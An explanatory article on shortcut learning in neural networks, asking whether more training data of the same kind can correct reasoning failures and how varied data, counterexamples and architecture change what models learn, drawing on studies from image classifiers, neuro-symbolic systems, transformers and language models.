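# Can more training data of the same kind fix reasoning failures in AI models, and what variety would?

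## The claim and the terms it uses

Shortcut learning happens when a machine-learning model learns a rule that gives right answers on its training examples but is not the rule its designers wanted. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes image classifiers that recognise cows by the grass around them and fail on a cow at the beach. A well-known objection to fixing shortcuts with more training data is that new examples from the same source will fit the shortcut as well as the old ones did, so no number of them will correct it. The objection is partly right, and how far it holds depends on what "the same source" means and how often examples from that source contradict the shortcut.

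### Training, samples and tests

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable parameters. For each input, it assigns a probability to every possible answer. Training adjusts the parameters to lower a loss, a number that measures how bad the answers are. The usual loss for classification is cross-entropy, −log q, where q is the probability the network assigned to the right answer. The loss is zero when q is 1, about 0.69 when q is one half, and grows without limit as q approaches zero. The training algorithm computes the average loss over a batch of examples, moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the average, and repeats this many times.

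Developers first train a large language model this way on ordinary text, where the right answer is the next token (a word or a piece of one). Post-training then uses either supervised fine-tuning on example answers or reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. The loss depends only on the outputs, so two rules that give the same probabilities on every training example have the same loss, even if one is the intended rule (the one correct on every valid input) and the other gives nonsense outside the training set.

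Statisticians treat training examples as independent draws from a probability distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible pair of input and answer. An in-distribution (ID) test uses fresh draws from the distribution that supplied the training data. In practice, researchers shuffle their data and hold some back. A good score on the held-back part shows that the model has not just memorised its examples. An out-of-distribution (OOD) test uses a different distribution over inputs on which the intended rule still holds. The rule must still hold because the test needs right answers. As Geirhos and colleagues point out, testing a photograph classifier on white noise would change the distribution, but white noise has no right label.

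The present usage of "shortcut" goes back to Geirhos and colleagues, who illustrate it with a toy experiment. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but dropped to random guessing when the positions no longer matched. At least three rules fit the training pictures. The network could go by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by location. All three pass the ID test, so the test cannot show which one the network learned. Shape was the intended rule, though nothing in the pictures indicated that, and the network had learned location. A convolutional network could not have learned this shortcut, because its design makes its output largely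 independent of an object's position, so the result depended on the network's design as well as the data.

The same article contains an early form of the claim about more data. It says that opportunities for shortcuts "rarely disappear by adding more data", which allows for exceptions and is based on a survey of failures in the image and language models of the time. Later work has found the same pattern in language models trained with newer methods. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) describes models trained to answer questions about what the characters in a story believe. When the training data contained shortcuts, the models became more accurate on similar questions but still failed on harder ones about what characters believe about other people's beliefs. This happened with both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which suggests that the data was the cause.

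### Meaning and surface form

"Semantic distribution" is not a standard term. It stands here for the probabilities with which a data source produces different meanings (topics, problem types, solution methods), as opposed to different wordings. To make this precise, split a text into a meaning m and a surface form s. The probability of the text is then

P(m, s) = P(m) × P(s | m).

The first factor, P(m), is the semantic distribution. The second, P(s | m), gives the chance of each wording once the meaning is fixed. Suppose a program takes one sum about apples and writes a million paraphrases of it. This greatly changes P(s | m) but leaves all the weight of P(m) on that one sum. The term "semantic distribution" is easy to confuse with "distributional semantics", which *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) explains is the established name for the idea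 that one can estimate a word's meaning from the way people use it in text.

The split between meaning and surface form is not always clear. Changing five apples to six strictly gives a problem a new meaning, but the difference is minor, so anyone who counts meanings must first decide how finely to sort them. Shortcuts can also lie in a problem's content as well as its surface form. If every training problem about apples happened to call for addition, "apples, therefore add" would be a shortcut that rewording could not remove. *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* (2026) uses a related but different division, into the logical structure that the answer requires, shortcut features, and noise. Its examples of shortcut features, such as particular variable names or trigger words, all lie in the wording. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) separates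 superficial misleading features, such as token counts, from structural ones, such as the shape of the graph that connects the steps of a deduction.

A training set's coverage is the share of the meanings, tasks or combinations of interest that it contains, so coverage always refers to a target. Its diversity is how spread out it is by some stated measure, without reference to a target. Its effective sample size is the number of independent examples that would provide as much training signal as its actual, partly redundant ones. For the million paraphrases, this number is presumably far below a million. A scaling law is a fitted formula for how a model's loss falls as data, parameters or computing power grow.

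### The word "altogether"

Arithmetic word problems supply a convenient example, because children take the same shortcut. *Robust Understanding of Word Problems with Extraneous Information* gives the rule that younger pupils may use: if the word "altogether" occurs in the problem, add the two quantities in it. For many simple problems the rule works. Jose has five apples and Carlos has two; how many do they have altogether? Seven. Now turn the problem round. Altogether, Jose and Carlos have seven apples, and Jose has five; how many does Carlos have? The rule gives twelve, and the answer is two. (The pair is adapted from Schwartz (2023), in *Why Word Problems Are Such a Struggle for Students*, where the word is "together".)

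The second problem is a counterexample, a training example on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. The counterexample rate, p, is the share of counterexamples in the training distribution. The corresponding term in education research is an "inconsistent" word problem, one whose cue word points to the wrong operation. *The interaction of linguistic and arithmetic factors affects adult performance* gives the example of a man who "spent" 74 euros and has 23 left, where finding the original sum takes addition.

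Teachers teach key-word rules, and Powell and Fuchs (2018), in *Effective word-problem instruction*, warn that these rules frequently produce wrong answers. Schwartz reports a later analysis by Powell and colleagues of more than 200 problems from American state tests. Key words led to the right operation in fewer than half of the single-step problems and under a tenth of the multistep ones. Anyone who learned from those tests would constantly see counterexamples to the rules. The problem arises when training sets are written to a formula.

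Early research on language models used such training sets. *Are NLP Models really able to Solve Simple Math Word Problems?* (2021) showed that models could solve most problems in the standard collections without seeing the question, or with the word order discarded. On slightly varied problems, the best models of the day got fewer than half right. *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (Strohmaier, Van Dooren and colleagues, 2025) found that the most recent models it tested, which included GPT-5, solved standard word problems almost perfectly and had difficulty mainly where the real-world setting was problematic or absurd. The "altogether" example is therefore only an illustration, since leading models no longer fail in that way.

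### Three readings of the claim

Whether more data can remove the "altogether" rule depends on which of three situations one has in mind.

**No counterexamples (p = 0).** Every problem with "altogether" in it is an addition problem. The shortcut and the intended rule give the same answer to each one, so they have the same loss on ten examples and on ten billion. *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* assumes a formal version of this situation, in which the logical structure of the problem doesn't help predict whether the model's answer earns a reward once the shortcut feature is known. The claim is strongest in this case, because further samples don't favor the intended rule over the shortcut. The model could still learn the intended rule, but something other than the data would have to determine which of the two it learns.

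**Rare counterexamples (p small but above zero).** Perhaps one problem in a thousand uses "altogether" in a subtraction. The shortcut then has a higher loss than the intended rule, and a larger sample from the same distribution contains more counterexamples (about p times the sample size). In this case, the unqualified claim that more data of the same kind cannot help is wrong. It needs to account for how rare the counterexamples are and how strongly a model responds to them.

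If the designers notice the gap, they may broaden the distribution by adding subtraction problems that contain "altogether". Any improvement in the model would not refute the claim, which was about samples from the old distribution. It could be mistaken for a refutation because bigger datasets are often more varied too, and a report that "more data fixed it" may not separate the two effects. Broadening the distribution does not always require new meanings. If the old data already contained subtraction problems with the phrase "between them", rewording some of these to say "altogether" would produce counterexamples without changing P(m). Paraphrasing can break a shortcut based on wording if it breaks the link between the word and the operation, but rewording a single addition problem cannot do this, no matter how many versions are added.

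An image experiment in *Stable but Wrong* (2026) gives some idea of how much the counterexamples themselves matter. The classifiers had learned a shortcut, relying on a small patch unrelated to what a picture shows. The counterexample data consisted of clean pictures of cars and about as many pictures of other things with the patch added, all with their true labels. A control group of classifiers got the same pictures and labels without the patch. The experiment measured how often adding the patch changed a classifier's prediction on 9,000 test pictures, none of them cars. At the sample budget fixed in advance, the counterexamples reduced that share by 14.6 percentage points more than the control pictures did on average, and they reduced it more in all five repetitions. Five repetitions on one small image dataset is limited evidence, but both groups got the same amount of data, and only its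 conflict with the shortcut differed.

### Counting cities and counting chemicals

The word "altogether" no longer causes errors in leading models, but some failures that depend on what a problem is about remain. *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance* (Ríos-García, Alampara and Jablonka, January 2026) describes a test of counting. A model must say how many items are in a list separated by vertical bars. Each list contains only one kind of item: addresses, chemical names, cities, people's names, phone numbers or emojis. There are no duplicates, and every item counts. The test has 20 questions for each kind in each of four length ranges, the shortest with 7 to 17 items and the longest with several hundred. The semantic gap is a model's accuracy on its best kind minus its accuracy on its worst. A procedure that really counts would have a gap of about zero.

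The headline figure, a variation of over 40%, holds for only one model, OpenAI's o3, whose best and worst scores were about 41 percentage points apart. Subtracting the published scores gives gaps of about 24 points for Claude Sonnet 4, 14 for DeepSeek-V3 and 6 for Kimi K2. None of the four models is newer than 2025. There were 80 questions of each kind, so Kimi K2's gap amounts to five questions, and some gap between the best and worst of six noisy scores is expected by chance. The gap for o3 amounts to 33 questions, which is far too many to be chance. The paper also notes that the models that counted better had larger gaps, but this pattern is based on only four models.

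Several controls support the result, though not equally well. Neither naming the separator in the prompt nor tagging every item changed the gaps much for o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, so these models were not simply failing to see where one item ended. Another control gave all the lists about the same number of tokens, and gaps above 25 points remained for every model. That control is harder to interpret because a chemical name takes about 41 tokens and a city about 3. A 1,000-token list therefore holds about 24 chemicals or 300 cities, and lists with more items are harder to count whatever they contain.

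It is also uncertain whether meaning is the cause. When Ríos-García and colleagues scrambled the tokens inside each item and told the models what the separator was, the results looked much like those for intact items. They take this as a sign that the models respond more to the statistics of the tokens than to their meaning. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, found a related sensitivity in a task that doesn't involve meaning. They asked 205 models, some from 2026, to count identical symbols. One leading model counted the letter "a" correctly up to 89 when commas separated the letters, but only up to 19 when section signs did.

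More reasoning did not help in either study. When o3 reasoned more before answering, its accuracy barely changed and its gap tended to widen. Giving the models a tool for running Python code, which makes counting a list trivial, raised both accuracy and the gap in the three models that could use it. Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning used a median of 224 times as many output tokens, but the median change in how far a model could count was zero.

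To study the effect of training, Ríos-García and colleagues tested six models that another team had made from Tulu-2-13B, an open model with 13 billion parameters. That team had trained each one further on 60,000 examples from one of three datasets unrelated to counting. Average accuracy barely changed, from 22% to between 20% and 21%. But accuracy at counting addresses fell in all six models, from 16% to between 9% and 12%, while accuracy at counting phone numbers stayed at 20% in one model and rose as high as 30% in another. The difference between the kinds of things the models counted best and worst was 15 points before this training and between 16 and 21 points after it. Ríos-García and colleagues call the shifts unpredictable, but some of that is probably noise, since two models with the same training data and different training algorithms scored 30% and 23% on phone numbers. The experiment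 didn't include training on more counting problems, or on counting problems about more kinds of things, so it doesn't show which of the two would close the gap.

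## Why more samples can leave a shortcut in place

Even when a training distribution contains no counterexamples to a shortcut, the variety of the data can affect which rule a model learns. The number of samples has less effect.

### The argument from agreeing rules

If two rules agree on every input the training distribution can produce, they have the same loss on a sample of any size and on average over the entire distribution. "Go by shape" and "go by location" are two such rules in the experiment with stars and moons.

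More samples still help by eliminating rules that give wrong answers somewhere in the distribution, including most of those that amount to memorising a small training set. But they can't eliminate a rule that fits the whole distribution, and if f fits it, so does g.

The choice between f and g then depends on the learner: its architecture, its optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), any preference for simple functions, and its random starting values. For a Bayesian learner, one can write this down exactly. Such a learner begins with a probability for each rule and updates it according to how well the rule predicted each answer. Two rules that always agree get the same update, so

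P(f | data) / P(g | data) = P(f) / P(g).

If g is ten times as probable as f before training, it is still ten times as probable after a billion examples. Neural networks do not learn this way, however, and the difference matters in the copying task described below.

The argument depends on exact agreement. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) use a looser condition in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models with similar loss on the training distribution. If the procedure selects models only by that loss, its choice among them is arbitrary.

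"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" tests for underspecification by training the same kind of model several times and varying only details that should not matter, such as the random seed. It then runs stress tests, which probe behaviour that an in-distribution (ID) test misses. In image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records, models with about the same ID score behaved differently on the stress tests. This variation is evidence that the training data did not force one particular shortcut on every model, because the models would then all have failed in the same way. The models are from 2020 or earlier. Their ID scores were only about the same, so their losses may have differed slightly, and the experiments do not show whether models with exactly equal loss would also behave differently.

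In some cases the shortcut has a lower loss than the intended rule. D'Amour and colleagues call these structural failures. In their example, a skin-lesion classifier relied on the surgical ink around lesions that doctors had judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photograph doesn't show, so a classifier that ignored the ink would score worse on the training distribution. Training on more photographs from the same clinics would only reinforce the classifier's reliance on the ink.

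### Reading digits from their sums

Research on neuro-symbolic systems precisely defines a kind of shortcut that more data doesn't remove. In these systems, a neural network reads concepts from raw input, and fixed logical rules derive the answer from those concepts. In a standard exercise, the network receives two images of handwritten digits, and the rule adds the digits it reads. The training labels give only the sum, not the individual digits.

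Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, define a reasoning shortcut by two conditions. With some of the notation removed, they are

L(p, D, K) = max L(p′, D, K) and p(C | X) ≠ p*(G | X).

Here L is the average log-probability that the system assigns to the right answers in the training set D under the rules K, and the maximum is over every possible setting p′ of the network. The first condition requires that no other setting fit the answers better. C stands for the concepts the network reads from the input X, and G for the true ones. The second condition requires that the network misread some of its input. The definition excludes misreadings that lower the fit, since better optimisation or more examples could remove those.

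*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, a later overview by Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), gives an example with only two training sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. The network reads each image separately. Suppose it reads every 4 as a 3, every 5 as a 6, every 3 as a 1 and every 2 as a 4. Both sums still come out right. Ten readings of the first pair add up to 9, and six readings of the second add up to 5. Together they give 60 readings that fit the data, and 59 of them are wrong.

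A million new photographs of these two sums, each in a different handwriting, would change only the surface form and leave all 60 readings possible. Adding two new sums, 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8, changes the semantic distribution and leaves only one. The first forces the network to read a 5 as 5, which determines how it must read the 4. The second then determines how it must read the 3, and therefore the 2.

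Not every new sum would help, though. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) uses a training set with four sums: 0 + 6 = 6, 4 + 6 = 10, 2 + 8 = 10 and 4 + 8 = 12. These are four equations in five unknowns, so they don't determine the value of each digit. A network could read 0, 2 and 4 as 1, 3 and 5, and 6 and 8 as 5 and 7, and still get every sum right. Adding 0 + 8 = 8 to the training set would change nothing, because the network would read it as 1 + 7, which is also 8. Adding 0 + 2 = 2 would rule out this misreading, because the network would read it as 1 + 3, which is 4.

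It can be hard to tell in advance whether a training set allows such misreadings. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces them to symmetries in the constraints, meaning ways of exchanging concepts that leave every answer unchanged. Checking that no two concepts can be swapped is not enough to rule out shortcuts. The paper constructs a case that passes this check but still has a shortcut, because three or more concepts can be exchanged in a cycle (a is read as b, b as c, and so on back to a).

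### Every combination in the data, and still a shortcut

In their 2023 experiments, Marconato and colleagues also trained three types of system on data that contained every possible pair of digits. They kept training new systems until 30 of each type fitted the answers almost perfectly. Of those 30, the share that had learned a reasoning shortcut was 83%, 97% or 100%, depending on the type.

This happened because these networks processed both images together. Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*, point out that nine pairs of digits from 1 to 9 add up to 10. A network that reads the pair jointly can label all of them as 8 and 2 and always get the sum right without learning to read a digit. When Marconato and colleagues kept the data the same but changed the architecture so that the network read each digit separately, the share of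 systems with a shortcut fell to zero for all three types. For a network that reads digits one at a time, sums such as 3 + 3 = 6 are enough to determine every digit.

Reading each input separately does not always prevent a shortcut. Suppose the answer to a task is 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they are the same. A network that reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0 still gives the right answer for all four possible inputs, so more data for this task cannot reveal the error.

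Reading the digits separately had removed every shortcut when the data were complete, but it did almost nothing with narrow data. In another experiment, Marconato and colleagues gave networks that read the digits separately only 16 of the 100 pairs of digits, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. The networks scored 85 to 99 out of 100 on predicting the sums, but all scored below 1 on identifying the digits. The measure was F1, which combines how many of a system's positive identifications are right with how many of the true cases it finds.

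Two other remedies worked without any new pairs of digits. One was to train systems on more than one question about the same input. With three pairs in the training set, systems trained only on sums scored about 0 for identifying the digits, and systems trained only on products scored between 38 and 78. Systems trained on both scored at least 98. The other remedy was to label a few digits directly. Galván-López and colleagues gave their system one labelled image of each digit, plus altered copies of those images, and it correctly identified 96% of the digits in the even-and-odd task. An earlier method without the labelled images identified 27%. The two methods differ in other ways too, but the labels provide exactly the information that the sums leave out.

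The term "reasoning shortcut" is somewhat broader than "shortcut" as defined earlier. If the training data contain only the two sums 4 + 5 and 3 + 2, a system that misreads the digits can get new sums wrong, so the misreading is a shortcut in both senses. If the data contain every pair, the system gets every sum right, and the misreading causes errors only when someone reuses the digits for another purpose, such as multiplication. The high failure rates on complete data therefore concern how the systems reached their answers, not whether they added correctly.

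### Variety without counterexamples

The new sums worked because they contradicted the misreadings, but more varied data can also help a model learn the intended rule without contradicting the shortcut. Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025), in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, prove this for a small transformer, the type of network used in current language models.

In their task, a special token called the trigger occurs twice in a sequence, and the model has to predict the token that follows its second occurrence. The answer is whatever followed the first. If A is the trigger, a training sequence might be

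k d m A r f k p A

and the answer is r. There are three irrelevant tokens before the first trigger, and three more between the r and the second trigger. Call this number the gap length, ℓ. It can vary from one training sequence to another, but the two gaps within a sequence are always equally long.

Two rules solve every training sequence. The intended one is to find the earlier A and copy the token after it. A part of a transformer that does this is called an induction head. The positional shortcut is to copy the token in the middle. If the second trigger is at position T, the answer is always at position (T + 1)/2. In the example, T is 9, and r is at position 5. The rules come apart when the gaps are unequal, as in

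k A r d m f k p A

where the answer is still r but position 5 contains m. Kawata and colleagues used sequences like this for the OOD test and left them out of the training data.

The model consists of one attention layer, which determines how much weight the current token gives to each earlier token. Training strengthens two kinds of link. A positional link connects one position to another, such as position 9 to position 5. An induction link connects a trigger to whatever token comes right after an earlier copy of that trigger. A training sequence with a gap length of 3 strengthens the positional link from 9 to 5, and one with a gap length of 4 strengthens the link from 11 to 6. Both also strengthen the induction link for the trigger A. When gap lengths vary, the sequences strengthen many different positional links but the same induction link.

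The length of a sequence matters too. At the start of training, the attention layer gives equal weight to all T tokens, so each gets a share of 1/T, and a long sequence strengthens its links less than a short one does. Since T = 2ℓ + 3, the effect is roughly in proportion to 1/ℓ. If q(ℓ) is the probability of gap length ℓ in the training data, the strongest positional link has a strength of about max q(ℓ)/ℓ, and the induction link has a strength of about Σ q(ℓ)/ℓ. The max-sum ratio is the first divided by the second:

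R = max [q(ℓ)/ℓ] / Σ [q(ℓ)/ℓ].

If every sequence has the same gap length, R is 1. It falls as the gap lengths become more varied, but how far it falls depends on which lengths the data contain:

| Gap lengths in the training data | Number of different lengths | Max-sum ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10, equally often | 10 | 0.34 |
| 1 to 100, equally often | 100 | 0.19 |
| 10 to 19, equally often | 10 | 0.14 |
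| 1 to 10, each in proportion to its length | 10 | 0.10 |

The ten gap lengths from 10 to 19 give a lower ratio than a hundred lengths starting from 1. When the shortest gap has length 1, its positional link is far stronger than the others, and adding longer gaps barely dilutes it. Matching the ratio for lengths 10 to 19 would take about 740 different lengths starting from 1. The first and last rows have the same gap lengths, so the two training sets are equally varied if we only count different lengths. But making the longer gaps more common alone reduces the ratio from 0.34 to 0.10.

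The main theorem covers a model trained on the exact average loss over the distribution, which is equivalent to training on infinite data. It gives two thresholds for R, both on the order of 1 divided by the number of different triggers. If R is below the lower threshold, the model predicts correctly for every combination of gap lengths that fits within its maximum input length. If R is above the upper threshold, the model gets some test sequences wrong. Because the theorem gives only the thresholds' order of magnitude, it doesn't determine which side of them the distributions in the table fall on. A companion theorem establishes the same transition for large enough finite samples. Past that size, adding sequences from the same distribution doesn't move the model across the thresholds, but changing the mix of gap lengths can.

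The argument from agreeing rules doesn't determine which rule a learner will choose, whereas the theorem identifies distributions for which this particular learner chooses badly, however many samples it gets. The theorem also limits what one can conclude from the argument. Varied gaps contradict cruder rules, such as always copying position 5, but no training sequence contradicts the rule of copying the middle token. A Bayesian learner would therefore keep the same odds between that rule and copying what followed the trigger, however varied the gaps are. The transformer's preference does change, because it has to learn the shortcut separately for each sequence length but can learn the intended rule from sequences of every length.

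By the same logic, a greater variety of triggers makes things worse. Each trigger has its own induction link, so adding triggers spreads the training for the intended rule more thinly and leaves the positional links as they were. This is why the thresholds fall as the number of triggers rises. If gap lengths start from 1 and are equally common, the number of different lengths needed grows exponentially with the number of triggers. If the shortest gap length is instead roughly equal to the number of triggers, the growth is only linear, but longer sequences take more compute to process. Kawata and colleagues show that the least compute-intensive way to bring R down to 1 divided by the number of triggers is to use gap lengths from 1 up to the number of triggers, with each length appearing in proportion to its size. The last row of the table gives this case for ten triggers.

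They also trained the model on 8,192 sequences for many different ranges of gap lengths. Accuracy on unequal gaps tended to rise as the longest gap increased, and the model needed a wider range to succeed when there were more triggers. When it made mistakes, it often copied the token in the middle or the one at the position that was right for the shortest training gap, as predicted.

The proof depends on considerable simplifications. The model has one layer, and training consists of a single large step for each of its two parameter matrices. "Infinite data" therefore means a perfectly accurate step, and the theorem does not cover longer training. An induction head normally takes two layers, the first of which gives each token the identity of the one before it, but here the researchers supplied that information in the input. The model also encodes each position as a separate symbol, and they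 left other position encodings to future work. To see whether the result depended on these choices, they trained a three-layer transformer with a standard optimiser. More varied gaps again improved its accuracy on unequal gaps, but the transition was less sharp. This supports the general pattern but doesn't confirm the exact formula, and the task is still only copying.

### When easy examples are enough

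Quite different data work best for another task and training method. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies reinforcement learning in which the reward depends only on the final answer. The model gets a jumbled list of the links in two separate chains, each with n points, and a starting point in one of them. It must name the last point of that chain. Before answering, it can write down other points one at a time, and it stops when it reaches the end of either chain. It earns a reward if that is the right end.

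A model can earn almost the full reward by walking straight along the chain, or by staying on the same chain but moving mostly backwards and occasionally forwards until it eventually reaches the end. The reward therefore does not determine which route the model should take. Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that training leads to the direct walk, provided that the data include enough easy examples.

An example is easy if it starts near the end of its chain. The s-simplicity mass of a training distribution is the share of examples that start within s steps of the end. The theorem requires this share, c, to be above zero for some s that stays fixed as the chains get longer. It also requires all the remaining examples to start more than a fixed fraction of the chain away from the end, so there are no intermediate examples. The researchers think this second requirement is a by-product of their proof,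 because training also worked in experiments that included intermediate examples.

The theorem holds even without hard examples. The share c of easy examples can be 1, meaning that every training example starts within s steps of the end. The model still learns to step forward with a probability as close to 1 as desired from any starting point, including ones much further from the end than any in training. c affects only the bound on training time, which is proportional to n²/c, so halving the share of easy examples doubles the bound.

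Without easy examples, when every example starts at least a fixed fraction of the chain away from the end, the model's behaviour stays close to its initial behaviour for a time that grows exponentially with n. The analysis again uses exact averages over the distribution, so an unlimited supply of hard examples would not help. This happens because an untrained model sometimes jumps to a distant point or to the other chain, after which it is equally likely to finish at either end. If the chance of a jump is 10% at each step, a direct walk of three steps avoids one 73% of the time, but a walk of 50 steps does so only about 0.5% of the time. For distant starting points, the reward is therefore close to a coin toss and contains hardly any information about which steps were good.

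In the copying task, the model failed because it learned a rule that fitted all its training data. Here, a model trained only on hard examples fails because it barely learns at all. Short walks are essential for learning to follow chains, whereas short gaps strengthened the shortcut in copying. This difference comes largely from the model. Ran-Milo and colleagues' model has no information about position, so it cannot learn a positional shortcut. It also starts out treating all points alike, with a slight bias toward stepping forward, so what it learns about following a link near the end of a chain applies to every other link.

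The theory covers a one-layer model with simplified attention, but the researchers also tested the idea on language models. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model, with reinforcement learning to solve systems of arithmetic equations, and tested it on problems at difficulty level 15. Training only on level 15 gave an accuracy of 52.9%. Training on an even mix of levels 1 to 15 gave 96.2%, and a mix of levels 1 to 10 gave 91.6%, even though it contained no problems as hard as those in the test. A second model, which had already learned from worked solutions to simpler problems, showed the same pattern at level 20. Its accuracy was 43.2% after training on only the hardest level, 84.8% with all levels and 78.7% with levels 1 to 17.

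Training on samples from the test distribution was the worst of the three options, and the training loss had levelled off, so longer training was unlikely to close the gap. The improvement from mixing levels could have come from the added variety, since a mix is more varied than a single level. Ran-Milo and colleagues checked this by varying whether the data included easy problems while keeping the number of levels, the share of the hardest problems and the amount of training the same. Including easy problems still improved accuracy substantially.

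The most surprising part of the theorem did not carry over to language models. Models trained only on very easy problems failed to generalise to the hardest ones. Training on levels 1 to 10 was enough to reach level 15 in this experiment, but the researchers have not established how far below the test level the training problems can stop.

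## How rare counterexamples change the answer

More data of the same kind can help when it brings more counterexamples, but a model can fit these counterexamples without learning the intended rule.

### How many counterexamples a sample contains

In a sample of n examples, the expected number of counterexamples is np, and the chance of none is

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−np).

Suppose one problem in 10,000 is a subtraction problem with the word "altogether" in it. A sample of 10,000 problems then contains one counterexample on average, but about 37% of such samples contain none and give a model no more reason to reject the shortcut than if p were zero. A sample of 1,000,000 problems contains about 100 counterexamples, usually between 80 and 120. For a 95% chance of at least one, n must be about 3/p, which is 30,000 here. If p is exactly zero, no sample of any size contains a counterexample, and the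 argument from agreeing rules applies in full.

A larger sample raises the number of counterexamples but leaves their share at about p. The share matters because training lowers the average loss.

### A small share of the loss

Take a task with two possible answers, and suppose the model relies only on the shortcut, giving the shortcut's answer a probability of q every time. The model produces q from a score (the log-odds of that answer), and training adjusts the score. The slope of the average loss with respect to the score is

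(1 − p)(q − 1) + pq = q − (1 − p).

The first term comes from the examples on which the shortcut is right, and the second from the counterexamples. If p is 1 in 10,000, the first term is 9,999 times as large as the second at the start, when q is one half. Training therefore raises q until it reaches 1 − p, or 99.99%, where the two terms cancel.

By then the average loss has fallen from 0.69 to about 0.001. A model that applied the intended rule with certainty would have a loss of zero, so the shortcut alone achieves more than 99.8% of the possible reduction. Learning a different rule that also fits the counterexamples would lower the loss by only the remaining 0.001. With 100 examples in a batch, 99% of batches contain no counterexamples.

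Still, the gap is above zero, and a model that trains for long enough can close it. It can do this by learning the intended rule, or by keeping the shortcut and memorising the exceptions.

### Memorised exceptions

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, found that large networks tend to memorise. They trained image classifiers to recognise blonde hair in CelebA, a collection of face photographs. Most blonde people in the training pictures were women, and blonde men made up less than 1% of the pictures. They weighted the rare groups more heavily in the loss, so that blonde men counted for as much in total as each of the other three combinations of hair colour and sex.

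The narrowest network got 25.6% of new pictures wrong in its worst group. The widest networks fitted every training picture, including all the blonde men, yet got more than 60% of new pictures wrong in their worst group. They had fitted the blonde men using details that did not carry over to new pictures. Without the extra weight, networks of every size did badly in the worst group.

Extra weight does little for a large network because the network can fit every example whatever the weights are. Removing data worked much better. Sagawa and colleagues discarded pictures at random from the three larger groups until all four were the same size, which left 3.4% of the training set. A large network trained on the rest had an error of 15.1% in the worst group and 11.1% on average. The narrow network trained on all the data had about the same average error, 11.3%. Discarding pictures raised the share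 of blonde men to a quarter, so in this experiment the share of counterexamples mattered even though their number stayed the same.

A simplified linear model shows why. When such a model is large enough to fit every training example, training favours the solution with the smallest weights, measured by the sum of their squares. Memorising an example adds to that sum. With constants a, b and c, Sagawa and colleagues prove that

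shortcut plus memorised exceptions: at most a + b·pn

intended feature plus memorised errors: at least c·n.

The second line contains memorised errors because the intended feature is noisy in their model, as hair colour is in a badly lit photograph. Both sums grow in proportion to n, so if p is small enough and the model is large enough to memorise the exceptions, the shortcut's sum stays smaller however large the sample gets. Their theorem covers counterexample rates of up to about 1 in 2,000. In that range, a large enough model gets at least two thirds of new examples in its worst group wrong. At a rate of 1 in 2,000, a model with no capacity to memorise gets fewer than a quarter wrong, given unlimited data and extra weight on the exceptions. More data could therefore help a model of fixed size by exceeding what it can memorise.

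This result does not transfer directly to reasoning problems. The intended rule for subtraction is exact, so a model that has learned it has no errors left to memorise, and the comparison above would favour that rule. In other tasks, the shortcut can lower the in-distribution loss, as the surgical ink does in the skin-lesion photographs. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that this can happen in a regression model.

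The count np also assumes that the counterexamples are new draws. Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues (2024), in *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations*, trained a transformer with 80 million parameters on 2 million sequences of labelled bird photographs. In each sequence, about 10% of the photographs of each class contradicted the usual link between the type of bird and its background. The model still did considerably worse on such exceptions than on other photographs. All the sequences came from the same 4,795 photographs, and only 56 of these showed the rarest kind of exception, a waterbird on land, so making more sequences just repeated those 56.

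### A few hundred exceptions in a large dataset

Language models pre-trained on ordinary text can do more than memorise their training examples. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) studied MNLI, a dataset of 393,000 sentence pairs in which the task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second. A common shortcut is to answer yes if the first sentence contains all the words of the second. This gives the wrong answer for "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists" and "The manager saw the tourists".

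MNLI contains 727 such counterexamples, or about 1 in 540. A random sample of 10,000 pairs would contain fewer than 20. Tu and colleagues trained several models on the full dataset and tested them on HANS, a separate set of pairs built to expose the shortcut. A network without pretraining scored 49.9%, no better than chance. BERT-base, a language model from 2018, scored 62.5%. RoBERTa-large, which has about three times as many parameters and learned from ten times as much text, scored 77.1%. Larger models were more robust here, unlike in the CelebA experiment, though RoBERTa-large's advantage may come from its pretraining as well as its size.

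To check that the exceptions were responsible, Tu and colleagues removed training pairs whose right answer was no, beginning with those that shared the most words. After they had removed 6.4% of the data, most of the pretrained models were close to chance on HANS. Removing the same number of pairs at random had no such effect. The 6.4% amounts to about 25,000 pairs, far more than the 727 strict counterexamples, so pairs with a partial overlap probably helped too.

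Longer training also helped. BERT-base's accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs levelled off after about three passes through the data, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until around the tenth. Its loss on the exceptions took more than 15 passes to approach zero. One would expect this if the exceptions make up a tiny part of the average loss. A developer who stops training when the in-distribution score levels off will stop before the model has learned all it can from the exceptions.

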